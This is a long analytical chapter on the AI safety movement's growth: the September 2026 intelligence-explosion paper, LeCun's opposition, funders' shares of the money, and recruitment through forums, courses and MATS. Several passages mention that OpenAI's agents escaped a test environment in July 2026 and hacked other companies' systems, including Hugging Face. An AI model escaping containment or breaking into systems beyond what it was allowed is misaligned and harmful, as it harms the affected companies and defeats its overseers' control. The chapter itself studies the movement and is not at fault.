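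### The paper of September 2026

On 28 September Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and eighteen co-authors made a much fuller argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, and cite Good, who had coined the term six decades earlier. Another co-author was Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. In 2009 a panel he had convened for the main American association of AI researchers reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion.

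Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better systems, which then do more research. Whether this loop accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, which they call *r*. Each round of progress adds to the automated workforce, but new ideas also become harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the added workforce doesn't make up for the growing difficulty, and progress slows. At exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and above 1 it speeds up. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

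These conditions are demanding, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their data are limited and their assumptions simplified. The most serious doubt is about computing power. If research experiments need proportionally more of it as AI systems grow, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not produce an explosion.

They ask governments to do three things. The first is to find out how far companies have automated their research, for example by requiring regular reports or placing independent auditors inside companies. The second is to develop ways to control an acceleration, which might include limits on how fast capabilities increase and a requirement to run risky experiments on isolated networks. The third is to prepare society with emergency plans and safeguards against the abuse of power. They ask governments only to "consider" most of the specific measures,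 a mild verb that makes it easier for people from rival companies to sign. Even so, some of these measures would restrict what AI companies do, whereas the 2015 signatories had mostly asked for more research.

### Leaders, endorsers and people in charge

Among these insiders, Russell and Bengio lead AI safety research. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and chairs an international scientific report on AI safety. Research leaders like them create posts and decide what students work on. Hinton mostly contributes prestige, which counts as a resource in Frickel and Gross's sense. He gave up a job at Google and often speaks about the danger of AI, but he does not run a research programme on it.

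People from the movement, rather than the eminent scientists, did much of the organising. The Future of Life Institute arranged the Puerto Rico conference and the letters of March 2023 and October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety arranged the extinction statement. Alan Chan, the September paper's first author, works at GovAI, a research centre that grew out of FHI. This partly matches Frickel and Gross's view that scholars of lower standing do the routine work of a movement. But Frickel and Gross expected eminent people to start the movement, and here outsiders built the organisations and then invited eminent people to join.

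Amodei, Pachocki and Clark hold power in the companies that the AI safety movement criticises. Amodei could slow Anthropic's work himself, at least for a time, so his signature on a request to the government raises the question of why he doesn't. The letter argues that a company slowing down alone would fall behind without making anyone safer. This argument is reasonable, but it also allows a company to endorse the complaint and continue its work. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Such statements could mean that the movement has persuaded the people it criticises, or only that agreeing in general terms requires little of them.

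The companies have done more than sign. OpenAI temporarily stopped training models after its AI agents, programs that act on their own, escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into other companies' systems. By the end of September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models, as HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* reported. These are real burdens, though mostly on terms the companies chose. The company employees who co-wrote the September paper did so in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so the paper does not commit their employers to anything.

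Some of these powerful insiders were also never converts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had six authors, three of whom signed the July letter: Amodei, Schulman and Chris Olah, another co-founder of Anthropic. These three had worked on safety for a decade and gained power as the industry grew. Counting them as established scientists whom AI safety won over would exaggerate its success at persuasion. Hinton and Bengio are better evidence of persuasion, because they had made their reputations before they took up the complaint.

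### Eminent opponents

LeCun has as much standing as Hinton and Bengio and rejects the complaint. He led AI research at Facebook, later Meta, from 2013 and left in late 2025 to build his own company, AMI Labs. In an interview published in October 2026, he called Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

LeCun's technical objection is that large language models are the wrong kind of system to fear. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) describes a September 2026 lecture in Paris where he said that they are very limited and offer no viable path to human-like intelligence. He thinks machines must first learn how the physical world behaves. His company pursues this approach and has raised $1.03 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I.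 Race* (2026). He therefore has a financial stake in his view, as do many of the people who signed the July letter in theirs.

LeCun's objection does not fully answer the September paper. Chan and colleagues' argument requires only that AI systems become good at AI research, which takes place mostly on computers, and LeCun accepts that language models are already very capable at coding. A system that understands little about the physical world might still help to invent one that understands more. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether automated research could find the missing ideas.

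He also disputes what the July break-in showed. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked, and that badly designed barriers let them out. He considers such incidents entirely preventable. Each one may be, but someone still has to prevent it, and AI safety researchers could use the same facts to argue for stricter controls. LeCun worries more that large companies will use fear to obtain rules that keep out smaller competitors. That danger would exist even if the fear were justified, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge a version of it when they warn that a government could slow every company except one it favours.

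Other prominent researchers have been sceptical. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep learning team, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Opposition from researchers like Ng keeps AI safety contentious, as Frickel and Gross's definition of a movement requires. The field has gained eminent allies, but its target community remains divided.

### Endorsement and growth compared

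Belfield gives the founding dates of nine groups concerned with AI's effects on society, a rough measure of growth around the time of Russell's interventions.

| Year | What insiders did | New groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Russell's newspaper article | Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning |
| 2015 | Puerto Rico conference and letter | OpenAI |
| 2016 | Russell opened his Berkeley centre | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Partnership on AI, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Algorithmic Justice League |
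| 2017 | Several thousand researchers signed the Asilomar principles for beneficial AI | DeepMind Ethics and Society, AI Now Institute, the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |

Most of the new groups appeared after the Puerto Rico conference, as the hypothesis predicts. But founding dates are a crude substitute for staff numbers, since a group of three counts as much as a group of three hundred. Only OpenAI, Russell's Berkeley centre and, in part, the Leverhulme Centre were concerned with losing control of advanced AI. The Berkeley centre was also one of Russell's interventions, so it can't count as a separate result of them.

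Outsiders had begun to found AI safety organisations more often shortly before Russell's article appeared. MIRI and FHI had been the only two dedicated organisations for years, but the Cambridge centre where Belfield worked was founded in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in early 2014. Russell's support did not start this growth, though it may have sustained it.

Growth in organisations did not immediately bring acceptance. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) still called AI safety a "nascent research community" despite Russell's endorsement. One of them worked at Russell's centre, so they had little reason to understate the field's progress. AI safety had regular workshops at the big machine-learning conferences but no conference of its own, while research on fairness in machine learning already had one. Andrus and colleagues credit investigative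 journalism and legal arguments with helping fairness research develop, and their history of it mentions no famous endorser.

The effect of the 2023 endorsements is even harder to test. Silva counted 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, a substantial literature, but a six-year total cannot show whether it grew faster after Hinton and Bengio spoke. Counting signatures on letters would not show this either, because people can sign a letter in a minute without becoming safety researchers.

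### Why the dates cannot settle the question

Advances in AI could have caused both the endorsements and the field's growth. Hinton said he spoke out because of progress in language models, and the employees' letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in. Both developments were likely to draw people into the field even without the endorsements.

The table supports this suspicion. Russell had not been campaigning for groups concerned with fairness and accountability, yet they multiplied in the same years as groups concerned with losing control of AI. Something else was making people worry about AI, most likely the spread of machine learning into everyday use.

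The movement could also have influenced the technology. OpenAI's founders spoke of developing AI safely for everyone's benefit, and the company later released the language models that alarmed many of those who signed in 2023. If early concern about safety helped to create OpenAI, it also indirectly helped to produce the advances that led Hinton and Bengio to join.

A better test would compare how many of Bengio's and LeCun's former students and collaborators moved into safety research after 2023. Everyone saw the new models at about the same time, but Bengio joined the movement and LeCun did not. Azoulay and colleagues made a similar comparison between subfields that had lost a star scientist and subfields that had not. If Bengio's circle moved and LeCun's did not, advances in AI alone could not explain the difference. The comparison would still be imperfect, because students choose their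 supervisors, and some may have gone to Montreal because they were already worried about AI.

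## The few donors who paid for AI safety

For most of its history, AI safety has relied on a handful of rich donors who already believed that advanced AI could be dangerous. The largest are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving, the organisation they mainly fund, accounted for about 70 percent of recorded giving in 2025. The field would probably be much smaller without these donors. But because they already agreed with the movement, its income is weak evidence that it had persuaded sceptics.

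According to the resources proposition, a movement needs money to succeed. But a programme that disputes its field's assumptions has trouble getting money through the usual grant applications, because the reviewers tend to share those assumptions. A private donor can pay for the work before the field approves of it.

A patron who shares the movement's beliefs lowers the risk of goal displacement, at least while the two agree about the goal. FHI took European money to study human enhancement and had to write about that, whereas a donor who worries about AI will pay for work on AI. But such a donor's approval brings less prestige than a National Science Foundation grant, because it shows that one wealthy person finds the work convincing, rather than a panel of established scientists.

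Donors who share a movement's beliefs also create a difficulty for the theory. Frickel and Gross wrote about structural conditions that give a movement access to resources, which suggests conditions largely outside its control, such as the academic job market. But if a movement recruits its own donors, its money is partly a result of its success, and explaining the success by the money becomes circular.

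### The donors and their records

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the organization has given away $7 billion across all its causes, mostly from the couple's fortune.

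Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has risen steeply. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Estimates from within effective altruism put all spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019 and uses part-time recommenders to assess applications. In 2026 Moskovitz joined him as a funder and supplied $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main round. SFF also supports other causes, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a forum post that sorted recipients by what their websites described, put AI's share of that year's money at 86 percent.

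The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, typically $10,000 to $150,000, to individuals and new projects. It started in 2017 and had made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, by the time it closed in August 2026. Its departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
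| Coefficient Giving (technical safety, security and field-building) | $168 million | $351 million | More than $1 billion expected |
| SFF (all causes) | $41 million | $35 million | $64 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5–6 million | $1.2 million | $0.7 million on public record |

The figures for the two smaller funds come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, itself a platform for small grants, compiles from funders' own grant lists and announcements. The bulletin also covers the Future of Life Institute, which made eight grants totalling $7.1 million in 2025, a modest sum given how much attention its conferences and open letters have had.

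Published grant lists lag far behind commitments. In mid-October 2026, Coefficient Giving's public lists for its two relevant funds showed $287 million for the year, less than it says it committed in August. The lists did not include its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution.

### The collapse of FTX

The AI safety movement seemed to gain a second very large donor in February 2022, when the FTX Future Fund opened. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion. Its staff and advisers came from effective altruism, and they supported a range of work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety.

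ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) reports that the fund's staff had committed more than $160 million by 1 September. Regrantors, outsiders whom the fund allowed to make grants on its behalf, had promised $50 million. The total of $210 million is right only if the two figures don't overlap.

FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's team resigned. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they mentioned "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". *Future Fund*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the grants it made at around $100 million. If that means money paid out, grantees never received between $60 million and $110 million that they were counting on, though the figures are too imprecise to be confident in this estimate.

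The damage could also spread from one funder to another. Fortune (2022) reported a few days later that the fund had given $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, which advises rich donors and makes its own grants. Longview listed the fund's chief executive as an adviser. When a few people run or advise several grantmakers, a field may have few independent funders even if it has many grantmakers.

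Some grantees had to give money back. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid the bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong, had received about $4 million and spent nearly all of it. By its own account, it offered the estate a large share of its remaining assets, but the estate refused and later took legal action.

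The estate's deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, as *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains. Until then, a grantee might have had to return money it had already spent.

Older donors filled much of the gap. SFF gave $33 million in 2023, and Open Philanthropy remained the largest funder. Manifund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, both started that year. But some of the gap remained. In a later round SFF gave more than $19 million, above the $5 million to $15 million it had planned, and still published a list of organisations it would have given more money if it could.

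AI safety survived the collapse of FTX, so it evidently did not depend on FTX's money. But the collapse was an easy test, because the fund was only nine months old and few organisations can have relied on it for long. OpenAI also released ChatGPT that same month, which brought new attention to AI and its dangers. Losing Moskovitz's support would have been a much harder test, and the field depended on him even more after FTX collapsed.

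### Shares of the money in 2025

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, can also be used for donors. Each donor's share is its giving divided by the total, and the index is the sum of the squared shares. The index is 1 for a single donor and 1/*n* for *n* equal donors. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration.

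The amounts below are Manifund's figures for 2025, with the Future of Life Institute added to its main table. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit, and Schmidt Sciences distributes money from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

| Funder | Millions of dollars | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 71.3% | 0.509 |
| Longview | 60 | 10.5% | 0.011 |
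| SFF | 35 | 6.1% | 0.004 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.2% | 0.003 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 0.001 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.7% | under 0.001 |
| Future of Life Institute | 7.1 | 1.2% | under 0.001 |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.0% | under 0.001 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | under 0.001 |
| Total | 573.3 | 100% | 0.53 |

Nine funders gave money, but the index of 0.53 means funding was about as concentrated as if 1.9 donors had given equal amounts.

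Doubtful entries have little effect on the result. The $409 million for Coefficient Giving is the total of two public grant lists, and using Coefficient Giving's own narrower figure of $351 million lowers the index only to 0.49. Longview passes on money from several donors, but counting each of them separately would lower the index by at most 0.011. A few grants also appear twice, because some funders give to others in the table.

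The most important omission is company salaries. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers and supply them with computing power, but grant records don't include this spending. If, for illustration, AI companies employed 500 safety researchers at an annual cost of $1 million each, they would spend $500 million a year, nearly as much as all nine funders. Philanthropy's share of the field's funding could therefore be much smaller than these totals suggest. Most safety researchers outside the companies still need donor funding.

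The records are also poor for donors who don't publish their grants. Manifund keeps a larger database, called Trace, and fills such gaps with its best guesses. It defends them by citing an essay that recommends "made-up statistics". Even Coefficient Giving's figures are hard to reconcile. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about twenty times what donors gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, but by far the largest donor committed $168 million to its main programmes in 2024. Presumably the two figures cover different kinds of work.

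### New money in 2026

Manifund's expected totals for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion across thirteen funders. Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 54 percent and the concentration index to 0.33, equivalent to three equal donors. This would be a large change for a single year.

Much of the change depends on the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects it to give $250 million, but by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. Its programme also covers defence against biological and cyber attacks and AI's effects on young people. Without the foundation, the index would be 0.42. Other estimates are also uncertain. The estimate for Longview was $350 million in an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* and is $200 million in the current one, a target that Longview has since removed from its website.

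Some of the new funders distribute money from established donors. BlueDot Impact, which runs training courses, had made 1,276 grants worth just under $9.15 million by November. In September it took over Coefficient Giving's grant programme for people changing careers. Coefficient Giving supplied at least $25.6 million of the $71 million that BlueDot has raised. Moskovitz also pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors share evaluators. Including this pledge and his contribution to SFF in Coefficient Giving's total raises the share to about 56 percent.

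Other newcomers are more independent. The Astralis Foundation, which hopes to raise about $100 million in 2026, has more than a dozen donors and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. In September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million, though some of that is for animal welfare and other causes.

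Companies have given much less in grants. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, set up an AI Safety Fund in 2023 with just over $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared over $5 million, possibly more than half of the fund, which now seems to be winding down. In October 2026, Nvidia promised computing power, which it values at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Government research funding is still small compared with Coefficient Giving's budget.

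A far larger sum may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they gave away a tenth each year, that would be $37 billion, twenty times Manifund's expected total for AI safety in 2026. Most of it would presumably go to causes other than AI safety, and the amount depends on what the shares turn out to be worth.

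TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, to help investigate after OpenAI's agents hacked the developer hub Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood had received about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. That money came mostly from a Facebook fortune, so Redwood did not depend on OpenAI for funding. The article warns that if the next wave of donations comes from AI shares, the budget for scrutinising AI companies will rise and fall with the value of those shares.

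TNW argues that a crash would cut this budget just when scrutiny mattered most. A crash could make scrutiny more important, for instance if companies under financial pressure neglected safety. But share prices might also fall because AI was advancing more slowly than investors had hoped, which would make scrutiny less urgent. The conflict of interest is a problem either way. Coefficient Giving has dealt with part of it by donating its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, but donors who seek its advice can still hold shares in the companies that its grantees study.

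### Who chooses the topics

The most common complaint about concentrated funding is that it lets a few people decide what the field studies. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Coefficient Giving's position to monopsony, a market with one buyer and many sellers. A research group that the dominant funder rejects has few other places to apply, and one that expects rejection may never propose the work. The post also considers the reply that Longview, SFF and others already provide variety. The 2025 figures support the complaint, since the eight smaller funders together supplied only 29 percent.

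Coefficient Giving concedes much of this. It accepts that other donors could correct its blind spots and that it was slow to expand technical research when advances in AI made such work more useful. It also says that Good Ventures, the main donor, passes over some good opportunities, such as certain conservative groups that work on AI policy. Coefficient Giving says outside donors who take its advice can find grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures would fund. This figure comes from an appeal for new donors, so it may be generous. Even if the true multiple is lower, Good Ventures' refusals seem to have left worthwhile projects without money.

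Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than open applications, and it has been making decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute. Speed is valuable if dangerous AI systems may arrive within a few years, but it also means very few people check each judgement. The Long-Term Future Fund's successor argues in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that open applications turn up "projects nobody thought to ask for".

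Donors can also affect what members say in public. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommended grant to a researcher over public statements that it called objectionable and contrary to its values. The company that runs its grant rounds also doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Many funders would set similar conditions, but in a field with so few funders, one funder's conditions can influence how the whole movement presents itself.

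The argument about policy is harder to settle. Tallinn openly favours restrictions on AI, including speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Coefficient Giving pays for think tanks and for training programmes whose graduates have later worked in the American government. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that experts supported by philanthropy could later "get hired by the regulators down the line". Berger sees this as building expertise that governments lack, but critics in the industry who think safety fears are overstated might see it as a foundation training the industry's future regulators.

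Berger's defence is that governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He also thinks philanthropy suits causes with a strong ethical argument but no majority of voters. This is a good defence of paying for unpopular research. It works less well for legislation, which binds people who were never persuaded, and a critic would object to that same lack of a majority. But AI companies can lobby too, and without philanthropic money they would face fewer informed opponents in policy debates.

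Grantees have mostly responded by seeking more donors and disclosing who funds them. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its best grantees want each donor to supply only a minority of their funding, and it sometimes matches other donors' gifts to help them. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more to the organization, which collects data on AI progress. The list includes $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, about a third of a three-year renewal worth $68 million. Luke Muehlhauser, who had interviewed Frickel twelve years earlier, was one of the two grantmakers who recommended the renewal. The renewal is more than double Coefficient Giving's support over the previous four years, so Epoch may be relying on that donor more than before, though its disclosures let readers see how much.

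### Metascience and its patron

Metascience, the movement to study and reform research practice, also grew with the help of a large private donor. Its members complained that other scientists often could not reproduce published findings, especially in psychology. The sociologist David Peterson calls it a social movement for broad reforms, such as preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before collecting data. Scientists had worried about unreliable results for decades with little effect on policy. This time an organised group measured the problem, publicised it and built institutions to deal with it.

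Funders turned down proposals from one of its leaders, the psychologist Brian Nosek. For several years he stopped applying for grants in metascience and paid for much of his laboratory's work with speaking fees. In 2012 a website for sharing research that his graduate student Jeff Spies had begun to develop attracted some press attention. The foundation of the hedge fund billionaire John Arnold and his wife Laura then approached Nosek and Spies and gave $5.25 million. Nosek started the Center for Open Science outside his university in 2013. A former officer of the foundation later calculated that he had allocated more than $60 million to metascience from 2012 onwards.

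The resources proposition fits this history better than AI safety's. Nosek had a complaint, a programme and a university post for years, but he could build an institution only after the money came. Press attention had also come before the money, so the money was not the only thing that changed. But the Arnolds were outsiders attracted by the reformers' work, so their gift comes closer to the independent condition that the theory describes.

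AI safety also needed much more money than metascience. The $60 million for metascience is about a sixth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in one month of 2026, yet it helped metascientists persuade many journals to change their rules. Metascientists could ask editors to adopt a standard, whereas AI safety researchers have to find methods that may not exist yet and test them on expensive systems. A movement's budget is therefore a poor measure of its influence unless we also consider what it is trying to change.

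Peterson warned that imposing the same reforms on every discipline would cause resentment, and wanted reformers to focus on the problems of particular fields. He was criticising the reformers' strategy, not their donor, but a uniform strategy is easier to pursue when one patron pays for most of it, and the same is true in AI safety.

Advances in AI make it hard to tell how much the donors contributed to AI safety's growth, and the same is true of the eminent endorsers. Coefficient Giving says it is giving more because AI has advanced quickly and transformative systems may arrive sooner than it expected.

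By 2026, money was scarce for some applicants but not for others. In one small round hosted by Manifund, 581 applicants competed for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 received grants. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, was encouraging its strongest grantees to spend more and said there were more promising projects than people to work on them.

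## Web forums, student groups and training programmes as places of recruitment

AI safety recruits through web forums, student groups, online courses and mentored research programmes, most of which its members set up, often with donors' money. Frickel and Gross would call these micromobilization contexts, because members have sustained contact with potential recruits there. Thousands of people now pass through them. Hardly anyone has tracked the applicants whom the programmes rejected, so it is harder to tell how many participants would have joined the field anyway.

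### Why personal ties recruit

The idea of a micromobilization context comes from research on social movements, including the American civil rights movement. In 1964, Freedom Summer took student volunteers to Mississippi to help black residents register to vote. The sociologist Doug McAdam later coded the project's 1,068 application forms. According to *Networks and Mobilizing Structures*, an annotated reading list from the University of Wisconsin, he reported in 1988 that participants had many ties to other activists, and that their position in these networks predicted participation better than their ideological commitment did. McAdam considered agreement with the cause necessary but insufficient.

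McAdam's most useful comparison was between the volunteers and the no-shows, who applied but never went. Milan (2017), in *Activism and social linkages*, reports his conclusion that the volunteers were hardly more committed than the no-shows but had closer ties to the project. Both groups had heard the message and agreed with it, so it could not alone explain why only some went.

Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980), in *Social Networks and Social Movements*, questioned the habit of explaining recruitment by people's psychology and motives. McAdam described "bloc recruitment", in which a movement draws in people who already belong to the same organisation and know each other. *How “micro” does the sociology of social movements need to go?* (2023) gives his examples of black churches, colleges and local chapters of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

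Personal ties do not always matter this much. Students' positions in the network of campus organisations predicted who went to Mississippi from the University of Wisconsin, but not from Berkeley. People also choose friends who share their opinions, so some of their friends' apparent influence may be agreement that predates the friendship. Recruits to AI safety risk only their careers, so personal ties may matter less to them than they did to the Mississippi volunteers.

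### The forums

LessWrong is the oldest of AI safety's three main forums. Yudkowsky started it in 2009 as a site about reasoning, and AI gradually became one of its main subjects. The Alignment Forum is for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post directly. The Effective Altruism Forum covers charity, careers and global problems in general. Its topic page on recruitment and related work, *Building the field of AI safety*, defines field-building as efforts to grow, shape or improve AI safety "as an intellectual community".

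A newcomer usually starts by reading, then comments, and may eventually write a post, which other users reply to and vote on. A good post can attract a collaborator or an employer, even if its author has no degree. Readers also find the other settings through the forums, where programmes such as MATS, a research fellowship, announce their application rounds.

Forums are hard to reconcile with the recruitment proposition, because a person can read LessWrong for years without interacting with anyone. But someone who argues with the same dozen users every week has sustained contact with members. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he came across a 2023 article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). He now runs a non-profit that warns the public about AI. An article drew him in rather than personal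 contact, although he presumably needed contacts to turn his alarm into a job.

### Student groups and courses

University groups come closer to what Frickel and Gross had in mind, though students rather than departments run them. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* describes the Harvard group's eight-week introductory course, in which members read about how companies train language models, how the models might fail, what researchers know about their inner workings, and plans for controlling more capable systems. Columbia's group runs a similar course. According to CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship*, participants meet weekly in small groups over a free dinner and have no work to do between meetings. A student who is only curious about the subject can join with little effort, and by the end of the course will know several people who take it seriously.

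Organisers then look for the most promising members. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members of their group found AI safety roles that year, which they call an outlier. They advise other organisers to deliberately identify talented members during the introductory course and invest heavily in them.

Some groups introduce the most alarming ideas slowly. In *AI Safety University Organizing*, one organiser recalls presenting the course as an exploration of AI's risks and effects on society, without much emphasis on catastrophe at first. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research found that AI safety was much bigger than she had expected. Teachers often begin with easier material, and anyone could inspect the readings, but a critic could reasonably say that a group should tell people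 at the start what it hopes to persuade them of.

Student groups have become more organised as they have multiplied. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy handed its funding of student organisers to Kairos, a non-profit founded the year before. That autumn Kairos supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries. It also runs SPAR, a part-time remote programme that matches aspiring researchers with experienced ones, so a student can go from a reading group to a first research project through the same organisation.

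BlueDot Impact began as reading groups in Cambridge in 2021 and now teaches online. Its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022, and by 2026 the organisation had trained more than 10,000 people, including some in AI governance and biosecurity. Each course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. BlueDot Impact says in *Technical AI Safety* that it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Its staff look for able participants, introduce them to hiring managers, and give some of them grants to start projects.

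BlueDot Impact also advertises that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. A quarter of 10,000 people would be 2,500. But co-founder Dewi Erwan said on the BlueDot Impact blog in October 2026 that only two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. Both claims can be true if many of the 10,000 did not graduate, if the 25 percent describes only some courses, or if an impactful role need not be a full-time job in the field. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how many AI safety researchers the courses have produced.

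### From application to job at MATS

MATS pairs people who want to do AI safety research with established researchers from non-profits and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Its next fellowship lasts twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London, and MATS pays each fellow $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals, travel and computing. Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and more than 80 percent of those who apply succeed. A fellow may therefore spend over a year in close contact with people already in the field, which makes MATS the closest equivalent to a graduate programme in AI safety.

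*How many applicants made it to each stage?* is a complete record of the selection for MATS's summer 2026 fellowship. It is part of an unsigned working analysis from May 2026 that appears to be MATS's own. Language models did much of the early screening and scoring, and mentors then chose among the remaining applicants.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
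| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Invited to an interview or work test | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

MATS reports that 75 percent of the alumni who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. If everyone offered a place in this cohort accepted, and the same share later worked in the field, the cohort would supply about 95 people, or 4.3 percent of applicants.

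Many of the 95 MATS participants who went into AI safety might have done so without the programme, since its mentors chose 126 people out of 2,203 partly because they looked likely to become good safety researchers. If 60 percent of the 126 would have entered the field anyway, MATS raised the rate by 15 percentage points and added about 19 people. If only 20 percent would have, it added about 69. The numbers of applicants, participants and entrants would be the same in both cases, so they can't show how many people MATS added.

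MATS could learn which case is closer to the truth by following the 63 people whom mentors ranked but who did not get an offer. They had passed every earlier stage, so they should resemble the successful applicants far more than the other two thousand do. Luck also seems to play a large part in which of the ranked applicants get offers. MATS (2026) found that application information explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later evaluations, depending on the cohort.

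MATS would need to combine several cohorts to make this comparison. With groups of 126 and 63 people and employment rates of 75 and 60 percent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points, almost as large as the difference itself. Some rejected applicants also reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 people in the summer 2026 pool who had applied before, about 26 percent. If some of the 63 got into a later cohort, a difference between the two groups would be harder to detect.

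*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reviews 17 programmes and finds none with a comparison group. Those that discuss what would have happened without the programme ask their participants to guess. Yet all 17 score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so applicants who narrowly missed selection could serve as a comparison group. Only two programmes publish the response rate for the survey behind their results. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full.

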